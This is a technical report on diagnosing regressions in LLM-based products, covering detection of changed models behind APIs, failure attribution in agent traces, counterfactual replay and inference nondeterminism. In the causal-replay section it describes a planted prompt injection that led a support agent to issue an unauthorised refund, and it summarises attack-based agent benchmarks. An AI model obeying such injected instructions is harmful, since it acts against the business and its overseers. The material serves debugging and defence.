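Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a test that needs only the output tokens (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). It uses "border inputs", which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the answer.

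Such ties are sensitive because lower temperatures magnify differences between scores. If a model gives two tokens the scores z₁ and z₂, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature T is e^((z₁ − z₂)/T). Suppose the scores are equal, so each token appears half the time, and an update then raises the first score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, and by the sample-size formula, detecting that change takes about 630,000 answers per version. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the second token almost never appears and a few answers are enough to detect the change.

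Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and small variations between runs make them common in practice. To find inputs that produce ties, called border inputs, the researchers sent short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints.

Each check then sends five of these prompts three times each. If nothing has changed and two tokens are evenly tied, a prompt still gives the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, so one such result is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would do so only about once in 4⁵ = 1,024 checks. On a larger set of altered models, this test reached an accuracy of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The closest competitor that used only output tokens reached 0.88 at $67 a year.

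The test found eight lasting changes over 23 days of daily checks on 53 live endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of them. On January 29, 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer whose traces contained only the requested name would have recorded the same model name before and after the change. Two other changes, on endpoints for a DeepSeek model at other providers, may have been similar replacements.

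Both tests can detect a change but can't identify its cause. New weights, an edited system prompt, a different chip or a new compiler version can all shift the same probabilities. The tests also don't measure quality. In one of the 37 earlier cases, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the software that converts tokens into text. If the refund team gets an alert in the same week its assistant gets worse, it has good reason to run its own test questions on the model, but it still doesn't know the cause.

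The absence of an alert is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. If a customer sends one probe an hour and 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server pool, a probe reaches that pool only about once in five days, and that one response would barely affect an average over many probes. A provider could also recognize the probes and answer them from an unchanged copy of the model, or make them more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI started requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

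### Incident notices from autumn 2026

Customers who detect a change may learn little more from the provider. On October 13, 2026, OpenAI reported degraded performance of GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex and in ChatGPT's Work mode, according to a copy of the notice in *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026), from the outage-tracking service Pingoru. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three of its developer interfaces as affected.

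In both opening notices, OpenAI wrote only that it was investigating. It didn't give a cause or specify whether the model's answers had become worse or requests were slow or failing. Such a notice still includes a date and a list of products, so the refund team could mark its traces from those hours and check whether the decline disappears without them. If the assistant was already failing the day before, the incident can't fully explain the decline.

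### Signed models and bills of materials

A developer can sign a model's files so that others can check they have the right ones. The signing software lists the hash of each file, including the weights and settings, then uses the developer's private key, a secret number, to compute a signature for the list. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and compare the hashes of their own files with those on the list. A valid signature shows that the key's owner approved exactly these files, but not that the model works well.

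An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model or product. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as inventories of ordinary software and later added entries for models and datasets. CycloneDX can include a model's architecture, training data, test results and file hashes. SPDX can link a model to the datasets developers used to train or test it.

If the refund shop had trained its own model, a bill of materials could link the hash of the weights to the hash of the training data, which would supply an identifier that separate tools often lack. But the list's accuracy depends on whoever fills it in, because the signature is valid even if an engineer forgets to include a dataset.

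Signatures and bills of materials describe files, but customers receive answers from a running server. After checking a signature, the server's operator could convert the weights to a less precise number format to save money, load an older copy by mistake, or route some requests to another model. Anthropic traced its three bugs to routing, a server setting, and the sampling software and its compiler, so the weights on every server could have passed a signature check throughout.

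If the shop runs the model on its own machines, it can narrow this gap by checking the signature whenever a server loads the weights. When another company runs the model, the shop needs evidence about the computation itself. Chauvin and colleagues describe two methods. The first, zkLLM, produces a mathematical proof that an output came from a particular model, but each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. The second, TOPLOC, needs much less computation because it uses a kind of hash that gives similar results for similar data, but the provider still has to cooperate.

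Customers can also use Token-DiFR on open-weight models. It compares a provider's output with that of a trusted copy, at temperature zero or with the same random seed (the number that determines the software's random choices). Customers can't use it on closed models such as Claude because they don't have the weights.

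## Finding the responsible step in a recorded run

Suppose the refund team has ruled out a change at its model provider. It still has thousands of traces in which its own software produced wrong answers, and it wants to know at which step each run went wrong. Researchers call this task failure attribution. The least demanding methods only read the trace, so they don't need a working copy of the old system.

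As an example, suppose the shop has split its assistant into several AI agents, and one run about the trail shoes looks like this:

| Step | Agent | Action | Uses results of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Router | classifies the question as being about returns | – |
| 2 | Searcher | rewrites the question as "gift return limit" | step 1 |
| 3 | Searcher | fetches ten passages | step 2 |
| 4 | Loyalty agent | updates the customer's points | step 1 |
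| 5 | Order agent | looks up the order | step 1 |
| 6 | Writer | drafts the answer "30 days" | steps 3 and 5 |
| 7 | Checker | approves the draft | step 6 |
| 8 | Sender | sends the answer | step 7 |

The customer never mentioned a gift. The searcher added the word at step 2, so the search ranked the outdated gift guide first, but nobody saw anything wrong until step 8.

### Searching backward from the error

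*AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) describes a program that looks for such steps without calling a language model. AgentTrace first turns the log into a graph whose nodes are the agents' actions. It links consecutive actions by the same agent, such as steps 2 and 3. It also links the sending of a message to its receipt, and an action that produces data to any action that uses the data. This graph is simpler than the provenance graphs described earlier, because documents and prompts have no nodes of their own.

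The program then runs a backward query from the error, following the links up to a depth limit. In the example it finds step 7, then step 6, then steps 3 and 5, and finally steps 1 and 2. It never reaches step 4, because no later step used the loyalty points.

Finally, AgentTrace ranks the steps it found:

score = 0.70 × position + 0.20 × structure + 0.05 × content + 0.03 × flow + 0.02 × confidence.

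Each of the five terms averages two to four features on a scale from 0 to 1. Position covers how early a step comes and how far it is from the error. Structure covers how many links the step has and how much of the graph lies downstream. Content includes words such as "error" and "maybe", flow includes changes from one agent to another, and confidence includes hedging. Wang chose the weights by trying different values on 50 separate scenarios.

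The main test used 550 synthetic failures in ten domains, including customer service and financial trading. Each had 8 to 15 steps and one planted bug, such as a reversed comparison in code. AgentTrace ranked the right step first in 94.9% of cases, while GPT-4 chose it in 68.5% after reading the whole trace. AgentTrace took 0.12 seconds per trace and GPT-4 took 8.3. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how AgentTrace would do against a current model.

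### Where the 94.9% comes from

Position features alone reached 87.3%, compared with 34.5% for structure alone and 28.7% for content alone. Wang had planted 60% of the bugs at steps 2 and 3, 30% at steps 4 to 6, and 10% later. A program with weights tuned on such data can do well by favoring early steps, regardless of what happened in them.

Wang replies that this is not merely an artifact of the benchmark, because in many real systems early planning and routing decisions shape everything that follows, so early mistakes do the most damage. Figures in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) give this some support. The decisive error came on average at about the sixth of 13 turns in 578 failed runs on one set of questions, and at about the third of six turns in 92 runs on another.

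But the average position of errors doesn't identify the bad step in a particular run. If most of a product's errors occur late, for example because its order lookup often fails, weights tuned on early errors will point to the wrong steps. Of the 28 cases that AgentTrace got wrong, eight had bugs at unusual positions, mostly late in the run.

But a preference for early steps can't be the whole explanation. A rule that always blamed the same step would be right in at most 60% of cases, and AgentTrace found 92.7% of the bugs that were at step 7 or later. The position features also include distance from the error, so part of the explanation may be that the software that generated the scenarios tended to leave a regular gap between the bug and the error.

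The published formula doesn't explain the 87.3% result either. One position feature measures a step's distance from the start of the run, and another measures its distance from the end. The formula scales both from 0 to 1 and weights them equally, so they add up to 1 for every step and don't affect the ranking. In a simple chain of steps, the other two position features (depth in the graph and distance from the error) cancel in the same way. The program that reached 87.3% presumably combined the features differently.

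The test also assumes that each failure has a single cause. In 12 of the 28 misses, more than one step was a plausible cause. One run had both a bad search query and an overly strict filter. Real products probably have more failures of this kind. Wang lists handling multiple causes as future work.

### Language models as judges

AgentTrace barely uses the meaning of the text, so it can't detect that the customer never mentioned a gift. A language model that reads the trace might detect this. Researchers call a model used this way a judge.

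Who&When, from 2025, is the best-known early test of such judges. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems, and human annotators named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The best accuracy at the time was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Naming the agent is easier because a run usually has fewer agents than steps.

Labeling failures by hand is slow, so Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) automated it in *Who&When Pro*. Their software replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inserts an error there, and lets the system continue until it fails. The correct label is the step where the software inserted the error. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs based on 26 existing benchmarks.

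Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, tested five recent models from Chinese companies on both benchmarks. The table gives their results on 58 runs from Who&When's hand-built agent systems and on 1,750 multi-agent text runs from Who&When Pro. They left out Pro's single-agent runs because models already solve nearly all of them.

| Model | Who&When, agent | Who&When, step | Pro, agent | Pro, step |
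|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 12.1% | 65.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.3% | 10.3% | 61.8% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60.3% | 12.1% | 47.9% | 61.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 53.4% | 10.3% | 51.3% | 59.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.6% | 3.4% | 40.3% | 52.7% |

On the older runs, these models find the step no more often than the best method did in 2025, though 12.1% is only seven runs out of 58. On Who&When Pro they find it five to fifteen times as often, most likely because everything before a planted error comes from a run that succeeded, so the first suspicious step is usually the right one. A natural failure may contain several harmless mistakes before the one that mattered. The refund team's failures are natural, so its results will probably be closer to those on the older benchmark. The strongest American models, which the table doesn't include, may do better.

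The models name the right step in Who&When Pro more often than the right agent, which is odd because the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. Qwen3.8-Max must have named the right step but the wrong agent in at least 7% of runs. A team can avoid such mistakes by asking the model only for the step and looking up the agent in the trace.

Specialized tools do better on natural failures. Su and colleagues trained a small, nine-billion-weight model together with the software around it, and it found the step in 29.3% of the 58 hand-built runs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* that judges tend to get worse as traces get longer. To shorten the text, their program learns what successful runs look like, picks the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed run, and gives the judge only those steps and their neighbors in the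 graph.

This raised GPT-5's accuracy on all 184 Who&When runs from 16.3% to 29.9% for identifying the decisive step, and from 44.6% to 62.5% for identifying the responsible agent. The best combination, which used a more elaborate judging method called CORRECT, identified the step correctly in 50.0% of runs. However, if the filter drops the decisive step, the judge may never receive it.

### Which step deserves the blame

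Benchmarks define the responsible step in different ways. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the definition from Who&When. A step is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action and rerunning the system from there would make the run succeed. The root cause is the earliest decisive error. In the refund example, it is step 2, provided a better query would have led to the right answer.

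*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the responsible step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, that agent is responsible. By this definition the responsible step is step 7, where the checker approved the draft. A judge that answered "step 2" would be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other. The refund team might want to fix both steps.

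Both definitions depend on what would have happened otherwise, which a trace doesn't show. Expert annotators have to estimate it, and they don't always agree. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators examined each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on which step was responsible was 0.91 for runs that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for programming runs that averaged 120. On a similar measure, Chen and colleagues' annotators reached 0.64 before they discussed the uncertain cases.

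A judge that disagrees with the label is therefore not always wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a benchmark that keeps several experts' answers and reasons, and scores judges in a way that allows for the ambiguity.

### What the judge has to see

A judge's accuracy also depends on what the log includes. Who&When's logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of its 184 cases, developers couldn't reliably identify the responsible step from these logs. In the refund example, an output-only log would show that the searcher wrote "gift return limit" but not the question it had received, so the judge couldn't tell whether the customer had asked about a gift.

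They then collected 220 failures from three agent systems, with the full inputs, tool results, agent settings and system design. They gave a judge software for looking up parts of the trace as needed and removed some of the information:

| What the judge could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No settings or system design | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
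| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Missing inputs made the cause harder to find than missing settings did, and the effect was larger for identifying the responsible step than for identifying the responsible agent. This is a good reason to turn on OpenTelemetry's optional fields for prompts and retrieved documents.

Chen and colleagues also compared ways of presenting the trace. A judge that read the whole trace at once found the responsible step in 28.1% of cases, compared with 12.9% for a judge that repeatedly chose the half of the run it judged to contain the error. Halving needs only five choices to search 32 steps, but one wrong choice discards the half that contains the responsible step.

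The judges in the table were given the correct final answer to the task. Without it, the accuracy of the best trace-reading method fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. A team usually knows the right answer after investigating a customer's complaint, but not for the thousands of answers that nobody has checked.

### Faults planted at a known step

An edited trace is an unrealistic test because its later steps don't react to the error, as they would in a real run. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, therefore built AgenticRAG-FP, a benchmark in which an agent searches several times before answering. They corrupt the results of one search and rerun the agent from that point. The agent may carry the error forward or recover by finding better documents, and a run counts as a failure to be diagnosed only if it still ends in a wrong answer.

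One question asks for the president of the new country that set up a truth commission with Satyo Husodo's birth country. The agent has to find Indonesia, then East Timor, then its president, Francisco Guterres. The software replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the second search's results. The agent finally replied that the documents didn't give the president's name.

Pothuru and colleagues tried four ways of finding the spoiled search:

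- A coverage rule looks for the words of the correct final answer in each search's results, and blames the first search with too few of them.
- A judge reads the trace.
- A "frozen" repair repeats one search with clean documents, leaves the other searches as they were, and asks for a new answer. If the answer is now right, it blames that search.
- A regenerating repair also repeats one search with clean documents, but then lets the agent redo everything after it.

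In the first experiment, the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and the software removed a search's results, replaced them with irrelevant ones, or added false or outdated claims. In the second, which also used GPT-4o-mini and an easier set of questions, it changed a single fact in otherwise relevant documents. The table shows how often each method named the right search, with the number of failed runs in brackets:

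| Method | Spoiled results, search 1 (43) | Search 2 (36) | Search 3 (21) | Altered fact, search 1 (91) | Search 2 (51) | Search 3 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rule | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Judge | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Frozen repair | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.59 | not tested |
| Regenerating repair | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.92 | 0.14 | not tested |

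The coverage rule's score of 0.91 is less impressive alongside its other scores. The first search rarely contains the final answer, even when nothing is wrong. In the example, documents about Satyo Husodo's birthplace would not be expected to mention Francisco Guterres. The rule therefore blamed the first search in 96% of the failures in the first experiment, wherever the fault was. Always blaming the first search would have scored 1.00 where the rule scored 0.91. A benchmark with faults only at the first step would therefore have greatly overstated the rule's ability to locate faults.

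In the first experiment, the judge did little better than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time with three searches. It picked the third search as the faulty one in 33%, 33% and 43% of runs when the fault was in the first, second and third search respectively, so its choice hardly depended on where the fault was. With altered facts, its choice did depend on the location. In one set of runs, it picked the third search in 2 of 20 cases when the fault was in the first, and in 18 of 25 when the fault was in the third.

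Repairing a search goes further than reading the record, but it can still misidentify the faulty step. Correcting the first search may not help if a later search still relies on the wrong name, and repairing a later search can supply the right answer even though the fault was earlier. Both repairs were applied to the earliest search first and stopped as soon as the answer was right, which makes early searches more likely to be blamed. In the altered-fact experiment, the repairs were limited to two searches, so the third was never tested.

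The samples are too small to rank the methods. The judge's score of 0.43 for the third search in the first experiment is 9 of 21 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.71. For altered facts in the second search, the frozen repair and the judge did not differ significantly. The columns also contain different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether diagnosis gets harder when the fault occurs later in a run.

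All four methods also received the correct final answer, so Pothuru and colleagues describe them as instruments for the benchmark, not as tools a company could use on live failures.

### Scoring components over many runs

With many failures, a team can look for the component that misbehaves most often instead of diagnosing each run separately. Chowdhury and D'Souza do this with SETA. It runs a system on an original input and on a slightly altered copy, records both traces, and checks whether each component behaves consistently. For example, adding fog to a photograph shouldn't make an object detector report objects that it didn't see before. If any component fails its check, SETA counts the whole run as a failure. In simplified form, the score of component i is

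FCᵢ = (failed runs in which component i was inconsistent) / (all failed runs).

Each component's share of the blame is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The method needs rules about what should stay the same, but not correct answers. It also has to run the altered inputs, so old logs alone aren't enough.

Suppose the refund team adds typing errors to its test questions and gets 40 failed runs. The search is inconsistent in 36 of them, the writer in 38 and the order lookup in 2. Their scores are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.05, which add up to 1.90, so the writer gets 50% of the blame, the search 47% and the lookup 3%. But suppose 34 of the writer's 38 inconsistencies occurred in runs where the search had already returned different passages. The writer may have been passing on the search's errors, and improving it might prevent few failures. The scores measure how often each component is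 inconsistent in failed runs, so they don't show how many failures fixing that component would prevent.

Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that traces show observed dependencies rather than true causal ones. They tested SETA on vision and text-recognition systems, not on language-model agents. In a railway inspection system, an object detector passes certain signs and signals to specialized classifiers. In fog, the detector scored 0.45, the speed-sign classifier 0.30 and the main-signal classifier 0.10. These scores add up to 0.85 rather than 1, so they don't seem to be the shares that the formula defines.

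In a simpler test with three image classifiers, SETA estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points. It ranked a custom network last, although VGG16 was 0.16 points less accurate. Neither test included a deliberately introduced fault in a known component, so the results don't show how often SETA identifies the faulty component.

### From a trace to a list of suspects

A trace can show which steps lie upstream of an error. In the refund run, this rules out the loyalty agent at step 4, but only if the log is complete. If that agent had saved a note to a shared memory, and the writer had read the note without the software logging it, a backward search would wrongly rule out step 4. Even a long log can have such gaps. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, concludes that detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

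Reading a recorded run can only identify upstream steps that might be responsible. Ranking these candidates is still useful because engineers can test the likeliest ones first. AgentTrace's top three candidates included the planted bug in 98.4% of its synthetic cases, so testing three steps would usually have been enough there.

A step that caused one failure may also be unrelated to the regression. As with backward queries on the provenance graph, the team has to compare the results from both versions.

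Even a weak judge can help with that comparison. Suppose the searcher's rewriting causes 100 failures in the eight-step assistant. The judge attributes 30 of them to that step and about 10 to each of the other seven, so it picks the right step most often even though most of its diagnoses are wrong. This fails if the judge's mistakes are systematic, for example if it tends to pick the last steps of every run.

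Comparing versions removes some of that bias, because the judge's habits affect both. In 1,000 requests, the old assistant gave 80 wrong answers and the new one gave 150. If the judge attributes 10% of the old failures and 30% of the new ones to the rewriting step, the number attributed to that step rises from 8 to 45, and the number attributed to all other steps rises from 72 to 105. The count for the rewriting step grows more than fivefold and the count for the rest by less than half, so the team should test the searcher first.

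## Re-running a recorded run with one thing changed

If the refund team suspects the searcher, it can use counterfactual replay: go back to a recorded run, change what the searcher did at step 2, and let the assistant continue from there. If the new run gives the right answer, the team has experimental evidence that the step mattered, which it can't get from reading the trace. But the team has to restore the situation at step 2 accurately, and a language model may continue differently each time.

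### A run as a causal model

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes open-source software that automates such experiments. The software treats a run as a causal model, a set of rules for how each event arises from earlier ones. At step k, the language model receives a state sₖ, which consists of the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all the messages so far. It picks an action aₖ at random, according to the probabilities it computes for that state. A tool returns a result oₖ, which becomes part of the next state. When the run ends, a rule chosen by the engineer scores the outcome between 0 and 1.

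An intervention changes one of these variables, and the model then decides everything after it anew. The software offers five:

| Intervention | What changes at step k | Example from the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | the model draws its action again from the same state | the searcher rewrites the customer's question again |
| Action | the engineer dictates the action | the query becomes "shoe return limit" |
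| Observation | the engineer replaces a tool's result | the ten passages no longer include the gift guide |
| Context | the engineer edits what the model receives | the old instructions replace the new ones |
| Policy | another model takes over from step k | last month's model finishes the run |

Since one answer is weak evidence, the software runs many continuations and reports how often they fail, with a confidence interval. Suppose the searcher rewrites the question 20 times, and the assistant gives the wrong limit in 6 of the 20 continuations. The estimated failure rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 52%. Since the recorded run failed, the estimated effect of redrawing the query is a drop from 100% to 30%, or 70 percentage points.

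Redrawing is also the right baseline for the other four interventions. Suppose the assistant answers a question correctly 70% of the time, and the team picks a run in which it failed. If the team deletes an irrelevant article and re-runs the search, about 70% of the continuations will be correct, and the deletion will seem to have fixed the problem, even though re-running the same step without the deletion would give the same 70%.

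However, redrawing can miss the fault behind a regression. If the new instructions make the searcher add the word "gift" every time, a redrawn query will contain it too, and the step will seem to have no effect. To find this fault, the team has to restore the old instructions or the old model at that step.

### The latest step that still matters

An agent often decides on a harmful action in an earlier step than the one that carries it out. In one of Shah's examples, a customer's message to a support agent contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The software correctly identified the decision step rather than the tool call that followed it.

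Comparing effect sizes would not always find such a step. In the refund run, the router at step 1 classified the question correctly. If the team redraws that step, everything after it runs again, including the searcher's query at step 2. The new query contains "gift" only 30% of the time, so the failure rate falls by 70 points, exactly as it does when the team redraws the query itself. Judged by effect size, the router appears as responsible for the failure as the searcher.

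Shah's solution is to choose the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Suppose redrawing the writer's draft at step 6 or the checker's approval at step 7 never changes the answer, because the outdated gift guide is already in the writer's input. The latest step with an effect is then step 2. Shah calls this the point of commitment because it is the last point where a new decision could have saved the run.

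The result can depend on how many continuations the team runs. Suppose instead that the checker, given another try, would catch the error one time in five. If the team runs 10 continuations from step 7 and two succeed, an ordinary bootstrap interval (which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results) includes zero, so the rule picks step 2. If the team runs 20 and four succeed, the interval excludes zero and the rule picks step 7. Both steps deserve attention, so the team should look at the effects of all the steps, not only the one the rule picks.

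### Two steps that fail only together

A rule that picks one step can't describe a failure that needed two. Shah tested this with an artificial run that ends badly only if two particular steps both go wrong, while a third step is irrelevant. The published total effect of 0.91 implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The failure rate then depends on which recorded actions the software keeps:

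| Recorded actions kept | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
| Only one | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the later step lowers it to 30%, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although the largest possible effect of redrawing both steps is 0.91. The point-of-commitment rule would identify only the later step.

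The software therefore also estimates Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over all orders of adding the steps. Here the exact Shapley value for each of the two steps is (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for them, and about 0 for the irrelevant step.

To compute these values, the software sometimes has to keep a later action while redrawing an earlier one. This is easy in an artificial model, but in a real run the later action may no longer make sense. For example, if the searcher now finds only the current policy, forcing the writer to repeat its old draft creates a situation that would rarely occur.

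Shah validated the two methods only on artificial causal models with known answers. In one test, the software correctly found the decisive middle step of a three-step run. These tests are a good check on the arithmetic, but they don't measure how often the software finds the true cause of a real agent's failure.

### Restoring the state

To continue a run from step 2, software has to recreate everything that could affect what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, divide this into three parts:

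- The environment, such as files and databases.
- The state of the running program, including its open files and its position in any stream of random numbers.
- The history, meaning the messages and tool results that the model receives.

Engineers can edit the history and leave the rest alone, but the edited history has to be consistent with what they left unchanged. If an agent has issued a refund and engineers delete only the message about it, the order database still contains the refund. The agent would then face a situation that no real run could have produced.

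Random numbers are easy to overlook. A program usually draws them in order from a long sequence determined by the seed. If a snapshot contains all the files but not the program's position in that sequence, the restored run will get different random numbers from the original.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp, who work at Salesforce AI Research, measured the effect in a test environment where tool calls fail at random. They left out the language model and used a fixed program that knew the right actions. They saved snapshots at 24 points, restored them, and compared what followed with the original run:

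| What they restored | States that diverged, with 5% of tool calls failing | With 20% failing |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot, in a program started with the original seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The snapshot and the position in the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| The state rebuilt by repeating all earlier steps with the original seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots in the first row had passed a seemingly strict test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp made five copies of each, all with identical hashes, and the five copies behaved identically in all 24 states. They agreed because they started from the same wrong position in the random stream. The copies differed from the original run in 38% and 83% of states, close to the 45% and 84% expected from unrelated random numbers. Detecting the error requires comparing a restored run with the original run or with a separately rebuilt one.

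Comparing only the final results would have hidden the problem too. The program retried failed calls until they worked, so it got the same final grade in every case. A language model might react differently to an error message, but the experiment didn't test this.

In a second environment, AppWorld, copying saved database files back into place had no effect at first because the program kept using the copy in its memory. It gave no error message, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp noticed the problem only because they had computed a fingerprint of the restored state.

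### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report such checks whenever they claim that an agent failed because of something in its history. They illustrate the need with ActBench, a collection of agent runs in which attackers try to provoke unsafe actions. About 85% of the successful attacks reached the agent through responses from online services, but about 85% of the classified tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that agents trust such responses too much. After adjustment for the type of attack and the risky behavior, the odds ratio for service responses was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that service responses were more or less dangerous than local files.

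Under the proposed standard, researchers would support a causal claim by restoring the agent's state, changing only the part of the history that they blame, and letting the agent continue. They could also use a cheaper method if they had validated it against such experiments. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four kinds of change:

- Correct an earlier error in the history.
- Keep a text identical but attribute it to someone else, such as the user instead of the agent.
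- Replace the history with neutral text of the same length, to test whether length alone causes the problem.
- Insert an error into a run that had none.

The apparent source of a text can greatly affect how a model responds to it. Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

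Each experiment should include a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which restored runs match the original when nothing has been edited. The kind of certificate depends on the claim. Researchers need exact replay, in which the unedited run repeats the original step for step, to claim that a particular run would have succeeded. If they claim that failures would become rarer, they need only show that unedited restored runs and original runs fail at similar rates, within a margin chosen beforehand. They should also show that their comparison can detect a difference when there is one.

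Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that none of the methods they examined reports the certificate it needs. Shah's software comes closest because it is designed to report how often a replayed model repeats its recorded actions, but Shah's paper gives no figures for this.

The standard is untested. Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed an experiment with eight versions of an agent's history but haven't run it. They estimate needing about 1,500 effective pairs of runs to establish agreement within five percentage points. A certificate also covers only the conditions of the measurement. Even zero disagreements in 24 randomly chosen states would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 14%, and these 24 states were not a random sample.

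### Why hosted models vary

Exact replay may be impossible when another company runs the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four pairs of responses they compared matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls gave identical results. Four pairs is a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed. But hosted models can vary even at temperature zero, where the seed shouldn't matter.

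The variation starts with the rounding errors mentioned earlier, which depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. If it keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 because rounding removes each 4, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that repeated runs give different results mainly because of changes in the batch, the group of requests that a chip processes together. A more common explanation is that the chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order. But when the company's researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, they got exactly the same numbers each time. The results changed when they changed the batch. With a large batch, each processor can add up all the numbers for its own share of the requests. With a small batch, some processors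 would be idle, so the software splits a single sum among several of them and then combines the parts. The additions then happen in a different order, which changes the rounding.

The size of a batch depends on how many other customers are using the server at that moment. A customer who repeats a request can't control this, so from her point of view the answer varies at random.

When two tokens nearly tie, these tiny differences can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then change as well. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that this particularly affects models that write out long chains of reasoning. Lu (2025), in *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, cites a measurement by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 different answers, the most common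 of which appeared 78 times.

However, different wording often leads to the same conclusion. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller Qwen model 1,319 math problems at three levels of server load. The text of its answer changed on 790 problems, but the final result changed on only 33. Hosted services can vary more. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* tested five hosted models on eight tasks, using settings that should have removed all randomness. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% across ten runs.

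### What identical answers cost

Engineers can remove this source of variation with batch-invariant software, which adds up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Two open-source programs for running models offer it. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* explains how to turn it on with a single setting, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduces a similar mode for SGLang.

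Repeatable computation can be much slower because the software gives up some of the fastest ways of using the chip. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant matrix multiplications took up to 36.2 times as long as standard ones, though multiplication is only part of a model's computation. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed a repeatable answer cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that such slowdowns may be why engineers mostly use repeatable computation for debugging and verification.

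Newer methods add much less delay. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines are batch-invariant on their own, and that the variation comes from the server switching between routines as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the relevant choices in advance. On two models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the built-in repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Engineers have to tune Detent for their traffic, though. One test took more than four times as long with settings meant for a different kind of workload as it did with the right ones.

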